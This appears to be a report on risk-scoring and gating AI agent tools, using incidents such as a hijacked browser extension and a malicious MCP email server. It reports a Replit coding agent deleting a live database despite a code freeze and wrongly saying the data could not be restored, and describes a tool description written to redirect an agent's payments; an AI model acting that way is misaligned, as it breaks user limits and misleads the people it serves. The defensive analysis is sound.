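A limit on access works even in conditions that nobody has tested. A program without a network connection can't send data over the network, whichever model calls it and whatever instructions an attacker has hidden. This is the best argument for scoring access, but it applies only when something enforces the limit, which MCP itself doesn't do.

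### A declaration that the system enforces

AgentBound runs each MCP server in a container that allows only what the server's manifest lists and the user approves. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 of the most popular servers. According to the drafts, 83% of the servers need outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% write them. Because so many servers need the same capabilities, the names of capabilities alone are little help in ranking servers. The specific folders and addresses the user allows matter more.

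The 80.9% approval rate overstates developers' support for the drafts. It works out at 17 of 21 manifests, leaving out four that were still under discussion, and nearly three-quarters of the developers never replied. The researchers also compared the drafts with manifests they had written by hand for 48 servers. Individual entries matched 96.5% of the time, but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Many entries are easy to get right because hardly any server uses a camera or microphone.

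Of the 29 wrong entries, 23 were missing capabilities. A missing capability lowers a risk score, which may go unnoticed, but in an enforced manifest it stops part of the server from working, so someone is likely to find the mistake.

The researchers then tested the container on malicious servers, one of their own and the rest from two public collections. It blocked all nine attacks that tried to go beyond the permitted files, commands or addresses. One was the hostile "Google Maps" server, which could contact only Google's address from inside the container and so could not reach its hidden one. The container blocked none of the attacks that stayed within the permitted limits. For example, a server for telling the time had a description written to make the agent use a different server to misdirect cryptocurrency payments. The container had nothing to block because the time server itself did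 nothing unusual.

The protection added little delay, roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to an average operation afterwards. But the test included only nine attacks, and its conditions were easier than everyday use because the researchers had written or checked every manifest by hand and one of them approved the permissions. A hurried user might give a server access to a whole home folder.

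Gao and colleagues tested a similar limit, a fixed list of permitted destinations based on AgentBound's network rules, on their harmful skills. The list reduced the share of runs that leaked data from 27.5% to 15.8%, but it blocked legitimate work in 5.7% of the runs with harmless skills. Three-quarters of the attempted attacks still got through. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by letting some attacks use a destination already on the list.

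Their own system sets a narrower limit for each task, covering who may receive data, what it may contain and how much the agent may send. It stopped every attempted attack and blocked no harmless run. They designed both the system and the test, and every attack involved sending data out, so the result doesn't cover attacks that delete files or weaken security settings. Still, the comparison suggests that risk scores should account for how narrow an enforced limit is. "Outgoing network access" could mean access to one weather service or the entire internet, and giving both the same score ignores most of the difference in possible damage.

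## Incidents: what a score would have shown beforehand

For three well-documented incidents, we can work out the tool's permission score for the day before the harm and the day after. In two of them, somebody used an update to add malicious behavior to a working tool. In the third, a coding agent deleted a live database without an attacker's involvement.

### Points for browser extensions

A browser extension adds functions to a web browser, such as blocking ads or filling in passwords. Its manifest lists the permissions it needs, and the browser enforces them, so a scorer has better evidence of what the extension can access than it has for most MCP tools.

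The security company Duo built CRXcavator, a scoring service, to help its own staff decide which browser extensions to allow. According to Duo's *About CRXcavator*, the service scans the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores every three hours. Its risk score combines permissions with factors such as code libraries with known flaws, weak content security policies (rules on what an extension may load) and missing details in the store description. A high score can therefore reflect broad access, careless programming or both.

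Delinea's *Risk Scoring*, the documentation for a product that controls software on company computers, describes a score that depends mostly on access. The score is a sum of points for permissions, plus a few adjustments. Up to 15 is low, 16 to 35 medium, 36 to 60 high and anything above that critical. The table applies the weights to two extensions, the ad blocker uBlock Origin and an extension by the security company Cyberhaven:

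| What the extension can do | Weight | Cyberhaven | uBlock Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change every website | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Intercept and change web traffic | 25 | – | 25 |
| Only observe web traffic | 10 | 10 | – |
| Read and write cookies | 15 | 15 | – |
| See the address of every open tab | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follow the user from page to page | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start and manage downloads | 10 | 10 | – |
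| Adjustment for an older manifest format | 5 | – | 5 |
| Total | | 85 | 80 |

The uBlock Origin score is Delinea's own example. The Cyberhaven score uses the permissions that Gerste's *Beware the Cookie Monster* lists from the manifest of version 24.8.2. Both scores are well into the critical band. Delinea explains that a critical score means an extension has powerful capabilities that deserve review, not that it is malicious.

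A tool's score can depend on how its developer words a permission. The writing assistant Grammarly requests access to all http and https addresses, which covers practically the whole web, but Delinea's scorer doesn't recognise that wording and gives it no points. Grammarly therefore scores 35, or medium. With the 30 points for access to every website, it would score 65, or critical.

Some adjustments reflect trust in how the extension was installed. Delinea subtracts 10 points if a company installed it through its own policy and adds 20 if it was installed from a local file, bypassing the store's review. A company that had rolled out Cyberhaven's extension to all its staff through policy would have seen a score of 75, although installing it that way did not reduce the damage it could do.

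### A trusted extension turns hostile

Cyberhaven sells software that stops company data from leaking. Its extension tracks file uploads, copied text and other data across websites, so it needs broad access.

On December 24, 2024, a Cyberhaven employee received an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store and threatened to remove the company's extension. A link in the email led to a genuine Google consent page for an app named "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee accepted, which gave the attacker permission to publish extensions in Cyberhaven's name. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee's account had multi-factor authentication, but that no prompt for it appeared and the attacker never obtained the password.

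The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. This version passed the store's security review and replaced the real extension. The malicious code downloaded its list of target websites from the attacker's server. Facebook was the only target on the infected computers that Cyberhaven examined. If the user was logged in there, the code collected cookies, an access token and details of business and advertising accounts. Cookies let a website recognise a logged-in user, so someone who steals them may be able to take over the account without a password.

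Cyberhaven's security team noticed the attack late on December 25 and removed the hostile version within an hour, according to the company's chief executive. Gerste says the extension had 500,000 users in total, but only some customers received the hostile version, and it could steal data only from those who visited Facebook. An outside investigation described in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) found more than 30 other extensions that the same campaign may have compromised. Together they exposed over 2.6 million users, not all of whom necessarily lost data.

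The permissions very probably didn't change. Island's *Cyberhaven and Extension Takeover Incident* reports that the attacker edited the manifest to run the new script on every page, but mentions no added permission. dmpdump's *Trojanized Chrome Extensions* reproduces the injected code, which relied on access to cookies, storage and websites. Version 24.8.2 already had all of these. Cyberhaven had reworked its handling of cookies in November but kept a restricted form of the function, so the extension presumably still had the cookie permission.

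Delinea's formula would therefore have given a score of 85 on both days. Some scoring methods use more than permissions; Extension Auditor's *Scoring Methodology*, for example, includes the pages on which an extension's scripts run. That would probably have revealed little, because Cyberhaven's extension already ran a general-purpose script on ordinary websites.

Users had no warning either. Chrome installs updates automatically and asks the user to accept one only if it needs more permissions than before.

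The score was also the same when the extension had a serious flaw. On GitHub, Reddit and Notion, version 24.8.2 identified users by looking up a cookie. A page on one of these sites, or on many of their subdomains, could request any cookie in the browser from the extension, which didn't check whether the cookie belonged to that page. Gerste showed that an attacker could host such a page on a GitHub subdomain and steal a visitor's cookies after one click. He reported the flaw in October 2024, and Cyberhaven fixed it a month later.

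| Version | Condition | Delinea's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8.2 | a malicious website could steal any cookie | 85 |
| 24.9.3 | flaw fixed | probably 85 |
| 24.10.4 | hostile | probably 85 |

A score of 85 was a reasonable measure of the damage all three versions could do. Both the flaw and the attack exposed cookies for sites unrelated to Cyberhaven, as the score implied was possible. The attacker used only part of the available access, since the same code could have targeted banks or company email if the server had sent a different list. But nobody could have used the score to tell a safe version from a dangerous one, because all three versions scored the same.

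RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* advises companies to pin extensions to a known version so that hostile updates can't install automatically. Pinning would have blocked version 24.10.4, but a company that had pinned the extension to 24.8.2 would still have had the cookie flaw.

Running the extension in a test environment might not have exposed the attack. Davis and Hodgkinson point out in *Add to Chrome?* that many extensions become active only when the user visits a particular address, which the tester may not know. A tester who never logged in to Facebook could have missed the theft.

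The most suspicious permission in the incident was the one the attacker requested from the employee, which was to publish extensions. An unknown app with "Privacy Policy" in its name had no obvious need for it, and a score for OAuth requests could have rated it as dangerous before anyone granted it. Cyberhaven has since required its security team to approve all such requests.

### One added line in an email tool

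The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the server could also manage templates and track email campaigns. Developers could download it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

Koi, a security company, found that the package had worked as advertised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal documents. On September 26, the public vulnerability database OSV listed the package as malicious (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted it from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but deletion doesn't remove installed copies.

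In this case it is clearer that the access didn't change. Koi describes the update as one added line and writes that "Nothing else changes". The package had no new tool, and sending mail was already its purpose. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights, a tool that sends email would get 5 points for an irreversible action, both before and after the update. A scorer that uses only names, descriptions and input schemas would also have had the same input both times.

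The 5 points were a fair warning that the tool could send private information to the wrong person. Postmark's own server would have received the same 5 points, because the package's developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The publisher was a more useful warning sign, but a permission score doesn't take it into account. Postmark had not released its MCP server on npm and had no connection with the package, so anyone who checked with the company could have rejected even the clean versions.

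Enforced network limits would probably have failed as well. The extra recipient was part of the email, so Postmark would have delivered the copy even if the server ran in a container that allowed connections only to Postmark. Such a container would have blocked a direct connection to the attacker's server, as with the hostile "Google Maps" server, but stopping the copy would have required a limit on who could receive the emails.

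Koi roughly estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day from 300 organisations. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, so both figures can be right only if nearly all of those downloads fell within about a week. Even if 20% of all 1,643 downloads were in use, that would be about 330 installations, some of which may still have been running a clean version. Koi calls its estimate conservative, but 300 organisations is therefore closer to an upper limit.

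Koi's product flagged version 1.0.16 because of a suspicious change in behaviour. Koi sells this kind of detection, but its explanation is plausible, since the update changed the code without changing the tool's access.

### Updates that need no new permission

These two cases follow an older pattern. In *You've Changed* (2020), Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos studied 922,684 versions of Chrome extensions, collected between January 2014 and April 2020, to find extensions that had turned malicious. They began with extensions whose ratings had suddenly dropped and whose users complained of things like spyware or scams. They compared the code before and after the drop and confirmed that 45 of these extensions were malicious. They then searched the whole collection for updates that had added similar code and found another 143 malicious extensions.

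Sixty-four of those 143 were still in the store, with about 2.5 million users in total. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average. The store removed some within a week, but many of the rest stayed up for months.

Pantelaios and colleagues note that a developer can avoid a later permission prompt by requesting more access than necessary from the start. They classed 28 of the 143 extensions as adware with unnecessary permissions. One type of these changed a page's background colour but had access to the user's location, cookies and web requests. A permission score could have given an early warning, especially if it compared the extension with others of its kind, as Mallojula and colleagues did with Android apps. It would have been much less helpful with Cyberhaven, whose access fitted its purpose.

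Some extensions can change their behaviour without an update. Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* describes extensions that had been dormant for years before a malicious update. After that update, each infected browser checked a server every hour for new code and ran it with full access to the browser's functions. The attacker could then change what the extension did from one hour to the next without changing its permissions or even its version number. A stale grade is part of the problem in such cases, but recalculating a permission score every hour wouldn't help.

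Agent skills can also get past scanners that check more than permissions. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that a harmless test skill passed several such scanners and reached many agents.

### An agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building apps. According to the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with it for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database were on Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent ran commands that deleted the live database.

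Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back, so the lasting harm was much smaller than it first seemed.

The agent had the same access before and after the freeze, so its permission score would have been the same too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". An agent that was supposed to be working on an unfinished app could therefore also change the live app's data. A developer who followed OpenAI's guide would have had good reason to rate that access high risk, because the agent could write to the database and delete records. That rating would have been correct and would have identified the cause of the harm.

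The freeze was only an instruction to the agent and did not limit its access, so a permission score would rightly have ignored it. Someone who judged the risk by Lemkin's orders would have thought the database was safer during the freeze than it was.

The successful recovery makes the exact score less certain. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights, a rater who asked the agent whether a deletion was reversible would have chosen 5 points, and one who had tested the recovery function would have chosen 2.5. The permissions are the same in both cases, so a rater also needs to know whether the backups work.

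After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying the change would "prevent this categorically". If the separation works as intended, an agent in development can no longer delete live data, and a score that accounts for this limit should fall. Replit also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. In the Cyberhaven and postmark-mcp cases, removing the hostile code didn't reduce what the tools were allowed to do, so it should not have lowered a permission score.

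A reviewer could have foreseen this kind of accident from a list of the agent's permissions, without finding hidden code or a dishonest publisher. The list would have shown that the agent could change live data, which was enough reason to ask whether it needed to do so at all. But the list couldn't have shown how likely a deletion was.

### The same scores without an incident

All three tools had access that deserved a warning, but they are in this comparison because something went wrong. Many tools with equally broad access never cause a reported incident. Delinea's formula rates 19 of 60 common business extensions as critical. Red Canary, a security company, found that its median customer had 30 different extensions. If the same share of those were critical, a typical customer would have nine or ten critical extensions. The score would not have singled out Cyberhaven's extension on December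 23, 2024.

Figures from Pantelaios and colleagues give a rough idea of how rarely a critical score would precede a known malicious update. They identified 188 malicious extensions among the 209,653 they collected, about 1 in 1,100. If Delinea's share of critical ratings applied to the whole collection, about 66,000 extensions would be critical. Even if those included all 188 malicious ones, only about 1 in 350 critical extensions would be known to be malicious. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could start only from extensions with at least 50 rated comments and must have missed some cases. It could also be lower, because some of the 188 may have had modest permissions.

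Three incidents can't show whether broad access makes harm more likely. That would require following high-scoring and low-scoring tools over the same period and counting the losses in both groups. Publicity also affects which cases are available. Cyberhaven published a detailed account of its incident, and Lemkin described his on social media as it happened, while a small company that lost a database to a low-scoring tool might never have told anyone.

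## Using a score to decide what may be deployed

A deployment gate acts on a score automatically, so a harmful tool with a low score can go into use without anyone reviewing it, and people can lose access to a useful tool because its score is high. A gate also gives developers a reason to lower their scores, which they can sometimes do without making their tools safer.

### How many flagged tools are harmful

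Suppose a company has to judge 10,000 tools, and 1% of them would cause a serious loss if it deployed them. Its gate flags 90% of the harmful tools and 20% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged tools, or 4.3%, are harmful. The flags are still informative, since a flagged tool is about four times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and an unflagged tool only about an eighth as likely. But if the company blocked every flagged tool, it would block 22 harmless tools for each harmful one.

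The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful tools among all the tools being judged. Nobody knows it for AI tools. ClawHub's own verdicts put malicious skills at 0.3%. According to Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, NVIDIA found likely malicious intent in one in twenty skills in its research set. Here is the same gate at different base rates, again with 10,000 tools:

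| Share of tools that are harmful | Flagged | Harmful among the flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,021 | 27 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 2,070 | 90 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 2,350 | 450 | 19% |
| 50% | 5,500 | 4,500 | 82% |

The last row shows what a developer would see when testing the gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless tools. A scanner whose flags are right 80% of the time in such a test could be right less than 5% of the time in a real registry.

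### Where to set the threshold

A low share of correct flags doesn't make a gate useless, because a missed harm may cost far more than a needless block. Let p be the probability that a tool is harmful, M the cost of a missed harm, B the cost of blocking a harmless tool and R the cost of a review. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the expected costs for one tool are:

- admit: p × M
- block: (1 − p) × B
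- review: R

Reviewing a tool costs least when p, the probability that the tool is harmful, is between R ÷ M and 1 − R ÷ B. If a missed harm (M) costs $50,000, a needless block (B) $1,000 and a review (R) $200, that range is 0.4% to 80%. The flagged tools, at 4.3%, are well within it, so the company should review them rather than block them. The unflagged tools, at 0.13%, are below it, so the company can admit them. A company without reviewers should block any tool whose p is above B ÷ (B + M), or about 2% with these costs.

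The table gives the total cost of five policies for all 10,000 tools, with three different costs for a missed harm:

| Policy | $10,000 per missed harm | $50,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | $100 million |
| Block what the gate flags | $2.1 million | $2.5 million | $12.0 million |
| Review what the gate flags | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $10.4 million |
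| Review everything | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Block everything | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | $9.9 million |

If a missed harm costs $10,000, automatic blocking is worse than having no gate. If it costs $1 million, missing ten harmful tools costs so much that the company should review every tool.

The company could also lower the threshold. Suppose the gate then flags 97% of the harmful tools and 40% of the harmless ones. The company would have seven fewer missed harms but 1,987 more reviews, which cost $397,400, so the change saves money only if a missed harm costs more than about $57,000. If the gate blocks tools instead of sending them for review, the same change causes 1,980 more needless blocks at $1,000 each, and a missed harm would have to cost more than about $283,000. A threshold that suits a review queue is therefore usually too low for automatic blocking.

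Real reviewers make mistakes. If they missed a fifth of the harmful tools they saw, the cost of reviewing the flagged tools would roughly double, from $0.9 million to $1.8 million, which is still less than the cost of automatic blocking. But reviewers who find 22 harmless tools for every harmful one may start to approve tools without reading much, and if they missed three-fifths of the harmful ones, reviewing would cost more than blocking.

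### Two trials of scanners

In September 2026, Alfred Churchill of the firm Workloft Labs ran SkillSpector on 53 skills. The firm had written six of them, and the other 47 came bundled with tools it used every day. SkillSpector rated 15 skills as safe and 23 as "CAUTION", and recommended against installing the remaining 15. Almost all of those 15 were official plugins, including one that helps users create skills. (Churchill gives the number of flagged skills as 39, but the two groups add up to 38.)

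The trial used only SkillSpector's pattern matching, so it didn't test declared access. In one plugin, SkillSpector flagged the phrase "ignore previous instructions" as prompt injection, but the plugin quoted it as an example of a folder name that the agent should treat as plain text. SkillSpector gave another plugin a warning about data theft because that plugin's evaluation scripts read environment variables and start other programs.

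Churchill calls all 15 verdicts false alarms and advises companies never to let the scanner block installations. The two explained findings don't prove that the other plugins are harmless, and software from an official publisher can still be malicious, as the Cyberhaven attack showed. Churchill also writes that such scanners catch the real threats, but the trial couldn't test this because it included no known malicious skill. Letting the scanner block installations would have removed about a third of the bundled plugins, without evidence that any of them was harmful.

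Raising the threshold might not help. In an analysis on ramimac.me, AI agents examined the findings for the five skills that each of eight scanners had rated worst, and judged none of the skills malicious.

A company can sometimes remove many false alarms at once by finding the rule that causes them. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research, which the library's maintainers check with Cisco's scanner. The scan of August 24, 2026 produced 988 findings. The 34 critical findings affected 11 skills, so a gate that blocked any skill with a critical finding would have removed 7% of the library.

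Three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. They fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and makes a network call. A skill that logs in to an online service normally does both, since it reads its own key and sends it to that service. The maintainers list this pattern as a systematic false alarm in their public triage document. They also offer a way to contest findings and ask users to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

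The triage covers an earlier scan, from July 27, and verification confirmed none of that scan's 33 critical findings. The document records one finding from a different rule as genuine, and the maintainers have fixed the problem. They wrote most of the skills, so they were largely judging their own work.

An exemption for this pattern has to be narrow, because a skill that stole another program's key and sent it to a stranger would match the same pattern. A company could exempt only keys that a skill names in its header, and only connections to the service each key belongs to. Eight of the 11 skills with critical findings name such a key in their header. Exemptions also need regular review because the library changes. In the four weeks between the two scans, it grew by nine skills and the number of findings rose by 171.

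### Google's review of data access

Google has used access as a gate for years. It sorts the OAuth scopes that an app can request into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted ones. Nango, which sells software for connecting apps, gives examples of each:

| Class | Typical access | What the developer has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | the user's email address | optional verification |
| Sensitive | sending email, most calendar access | verification by Google |
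| Restricted | reading email, most access to Google Drive | verification and a security assessment |

A single restricted scope is enough to put an app in the strictest class, so Google in effect uses the maximum rather than a sum. Google also treats reading mail as more serious than sending it, while Narayanan and Nagaraj give an irreversible action, such as sending an email, five times the weight of reading from an external service. Google's ranking makes sense for a company that mainly wants to protect its users' data.

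Google considers more than the class when deciding whether to approve an app. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the app to be of a permitted type. The developer must explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough and submit a video showing how the app uses each sensitive or restricted scope. If the app can access restricted data from or through a third-party server, a Google-approved assessor must also examine its security at least once a year. The whole process can take several weeks.

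Google's *Security Assessment* sets the level of that examination according to an app's scopes, number of users and other details, so two apps with identical access can face different checks. An app that has reached the highest level stays there in later years. Developers can skip the review for apps meant only for their personal use, as can companies for apps they write only for their own staff.

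Because Google enforces scopes, a developer who doesn't declare a scope doesn't get the access it grants. The easiest way to avoid the security assessment is therefore to build an app that needs less data, which also reduces the damage the app can do. This is the strongest feature of Google's gate. The assessment itself checks whether an app can handle data securely and delete it on request, which is weak evidence of what the developer will later do with the data.

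Google hasn't always applied the gate. In January 2020, GMass's *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* reported that the app Wordzen still had full access to users' mail although it had skipped the assessment.

### Rules for the Claude and ChatGPT directories

The Claude and ChatGPT tool directories check declarations more than they limit access. For the Claude directory, Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write through a general request function, even if its description explains which requests are safe. The developer has to split it into a read-only tool and one or more tools that write. Each tool must also be labelled as read-only or destructive, where that applies, and its description has to match its behaviour.

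Splitting tools this way makes the labels more useful. A single tool for all requests would have to count as destructive, so Claude might ask the user to confirm every harmless lookup. With separate tools, it can run lookups without asking and stop only before a deletion. The label then determines whether a person sees the call, subject to the settings of the user and their organisation, so a wrong "read-only" label matters more here than in the many agent programs that ignore labels.

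According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. A program can easily detect a missing annotation, but it can't tell from the annotation alone whether it is true. New servers go through an automatic scan and by default enter the directory with a "Community" label. Anthropic may then select some, based on their usefulness to Claude users, for a closer review in which people test every tool. An obscure server with dangerous tools might therefore never get that review.

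The Claude directory bars software that transfers money or other financial assets, however good its record, unless Anthropic gives written permission. This is a pure capability gate, so nobody has to decide how many points the ability to make payments should get. But the rule applies to a tool's stated function, so it may miss a tool that controls a web browser, which could also buy something if the user is logged in to a shop.

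A category can also be too broad. Pluto Security rated one connector as able to spend money and advised blocking its financial tools by default. It cited four tools as evidence. Judging by their names, three of them ("get_payment_method", "list_all_invoice_payments" and "retrieve_a_charge") appear only to read records. The fourth, "setup_auto_payment", probably justifies the warning, but a user who blocked the whole category would also be unable to look up an old invoice.

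For the ChatGPT directory, OpenAI requires a third label for whether a tool interacts with outside systems or creates public content. Wrong or missing labels are a common cause of rejection there too. One rejection notice, which a developer posted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, required an explicit "true" or "false" for each label and a justification based on what the tool actually does.

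The labels leave room for disagreement. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose tool creates a checkout link was advised to mark the tool as read-only because it changes no data. That is a fair reading of the label, although the link is meant to get a customer to pay.

Blocks without a clear reason waste developers' time. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one developer reports a fourth rejection of the same app, after waiting one to two weeks for each answer. The notice didn't include the name of the tool with the wrong label, so the developer had to guess. If most blocks are false alarms, as in the example of the 10,000 tools, naming the tool and the rule in each notice would reduce the time developers lose.

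OpenAI's gate also covers changes to a tool's declaration. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why ChatGPT still showed an old description and was told that a published plugin keeps a reviewed snapshot of its tools. A developer who adds a tool, or changes a tool's name, description or input schema, has to submit a new version. This stops anyone from quietly adding a "delete" tool after approval, but it wouldn't stop an update like the one to postmark-mcp, which changed the code without changing the declaration.

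### How people adapt to a gate

A developer can often get past a gate without reducing a tool's access. The invented server that can read files (2 points), open network connections (3) and run shell commands (5) scores 10, so a gate that blocks scores of 8 or more would stop it. If the score is based only on the server's description, the developer could lower it to 5 by leaving out the shell commands. The developer could also split the server in two, with one for files and the network and one for the shell. Each would score 5 and pass, but an agent connected to both would have the same access as before.

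If a deployment gate adds up points for every tool, a developer can lower the total without reducing access by merging several narrow tools into one general tool.

A gate also changes how the people who run it behave. If the limit is 8, a busy administrator may approve every tool that scores 7 without looking, although a one-point difference can depend on which expert chose the weights. In the example of the 10,000 tools, the gate let through 7,930, ten of which were harmful.

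The evidence for these changes is thin:

| Change | Evidence for AI tools | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring less access than the tool has | only predicted | malicious Android apps that request fewer permissions to avoid detection |
| Declaring more than the tool needs | only predicted | – |
| Splitting a tool across servers | only predicted | – |
| Merging actions into one general tool | such tools are documented, but not the motive | Anthropic's rule against them is part of a checklist of common reasons for rejection |
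| Approving anything just below the line | only predicted | a CVSS user who chose an answer to get the score that seemed right |

Wrong labels are well documented, but they aren't evidence that developers are trying to get past a gate. Many developers probably misunderstand the labels or forget them. A gate could also make declarations too cautious. After a rejection for a wrong label, a developer might mark every tool as dealing with the outside world to be safe. If many developers did that, the label would be almost useless for telling tools apart.

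A company can check its own records for some of these effects. If many more tools score 7 than 6 or 8, developers or raters may be aiming for the limit. Checking a random sample of the tools that passed would show how many harmful ones the gate misses, which can't be learned from counting flagged tools. To deal with split servers, the company has to give one combined score to everything connected to an agent.

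Enforcement makes under-declaring much less attractive, because a server that doesn't declare shell access doesn't get it. Splitting and merging would still work, because enforcement doesn't change how a scorer adds up the tools' points.

### Controls in place of a verdict

An organization can also use a tool's capabilities to choose safeguards for it, rather than only to admit or block it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, does this in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. The framework links capabilities, such as running code or carrying out transactions, to the risks they create, and those risks to technical controls. A team lists what its agent can do, decides which of the linked risks matter in its case and puts the matching controls in place.

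If each capability requires its own controls, an agent that runs code might need a sandbox, and one that makes payments might need a spending limit and a person's approval. Nobody has to decide whether a payment is worth 4 points or 10, and a long list of harmless tools can't weaken the requirements for a dangerous one. But choosing the controls still depends on expert judgement. A tool that can do almost anything, such as a shell, would need nearly every control on the list, and the team might be better off replacing it with narrower tools.

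Decision trees are another way to avoid adding up points. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees to decide which software flaws to fix first. In the version that CISA uses, an analyst assesses whether attackers already exploit a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from "Track" (fix on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix as soon as possible).

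Deciding which combination of answers leads to which decision takes as much judgement from the tree's designers as setting weights would. But anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which answer led to it. The question about exploitation also adds evidence of likelihood, which a list of permissions lacks.

SSVC rates flaws, so it would need different questions for tools. A simple tree might look like this:

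1. Could the tool, with the access it has in practice, cause serious harm that nobody could undo? If not, admit it.
2. If it could, does an enforced limit prevent that harm? If so, admit it with the limit.
3. If there is no such limit, is the publisher unknown, or does the agent read content from strangers? If either is true, block the tool until somebody has reviewed it. Otherwise, admit it but have a person approve each call.

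This tree would give more sensible results for the company's own shell tool and the unknown calculator than a gate based only on declared permissions. The calculator runs with the employee's full privileges, so it could do serious harm whatever it declares, and its publisher is unknown. The company would either block it until it had been reviewed or allow it immediately in a container without access to files or the network. The shell tool would need approval for each call if the agent reads only internal documents. If the agent also reads the open web, the tool would need a review, like the calculator.

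### Permissions for a single task

In October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that still limit an AI agent's access after deployment. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that an agent gets only the access one task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Companywide limits also prevent it from having more authority than the person it works for. An agent that summarises a contract would therefore have no standing permission to read the company's other files.

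Each agent also has a risk score, which Microsoft's software updates continuously using signals from the company's identity, device, cloud and network products. The score rises when the agent's behaviour moves away from what its user or organisation intended, so it measures observed behaviour, unlike a score for declared permissions. The two can support each other because permissions limit the possible damage from the start, while the behaviour score responds to signs that something is going wrong.

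The responses become stricter as the score rises. An agent may first lose write access but keep read access. The system can hold high-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the top of the scale it isolates or stops the agent. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent can't switch it off.

Graded responses make false alarms less disruptive, which matters when a score changes throughout the day. Suppose the system checks each agent 1,000 times a day and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. A company with 500 agents would then get about 500 false alarms a day. Employees would soon demand a higher threshold if every false alarm stopped an agent, but they might hardly notice if it only delayed a few write actions.

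Removing only an agent's write access may not stop data theft, since the agent can still leak what it reads through the web addresses it requests. If an agent has read something planted by a stranger, it might be better to remove web access before write access.

A behaviour score also depends on actions the agent has already taken, and the first bad one may be a wire transfer that nobody can reverse. The limits must be in place before then, so they must be based on what the agent could do.

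### When access alone is a good enough reason

A gate based on access alone is easiest to defend for an unknown tool whose worst case is severe and irreversible. With the costs from the earlier example and only a 1% base rate to go on, a $200 review is worthwhile for any tool that could cause a loss of more than $20,000. That threshold would be $4,000 at a base rate of 5% and about $67,000 at 0.3%.

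Those limits are far apart, so the decision for a tool that could lose $30,000 depends on a base rate that nobody knows. But a tool that can send money from a $2 million payroll account is worth reviewing at any of these base rates, and would still be at one harmful tool in 5,000. If nobody can review it, blocking it is cheaper than admitting it at all three rates, so neither reviewing nor blocking it requires showing that it is probably harmful.

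This argument works only if the gate uses the access a tool really has. It also depends on how much people would lose by waiting. If a company needs a payment tool today to pay its staff, blocking the tool would cost much more than $1,000. The company should probably have someone make the payments by hand until the review is finished.

The reverse, automatically approving tools that declare little access, is much harder to defend unless something enforces the declaration. If the limit is enforced, low access is a good reason to skip a review, because even a malicious tool could do little damage.

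Access alone is also a poor reason to keep blocking a tool once better evidence is available. If reviewers have read the code, tested the backups and found that the agent sees no outside content, the company knows more than the base rate. It may then be reasonable to approve only the version they examined.

Reducing a tool's access is often cheaper than reviewing or blocking it. If the payment tool could send no more than $200 in total, and only to approved suppliers, a 1% chance of losing the full amount would cost $2 on average, far less than the $200 review.
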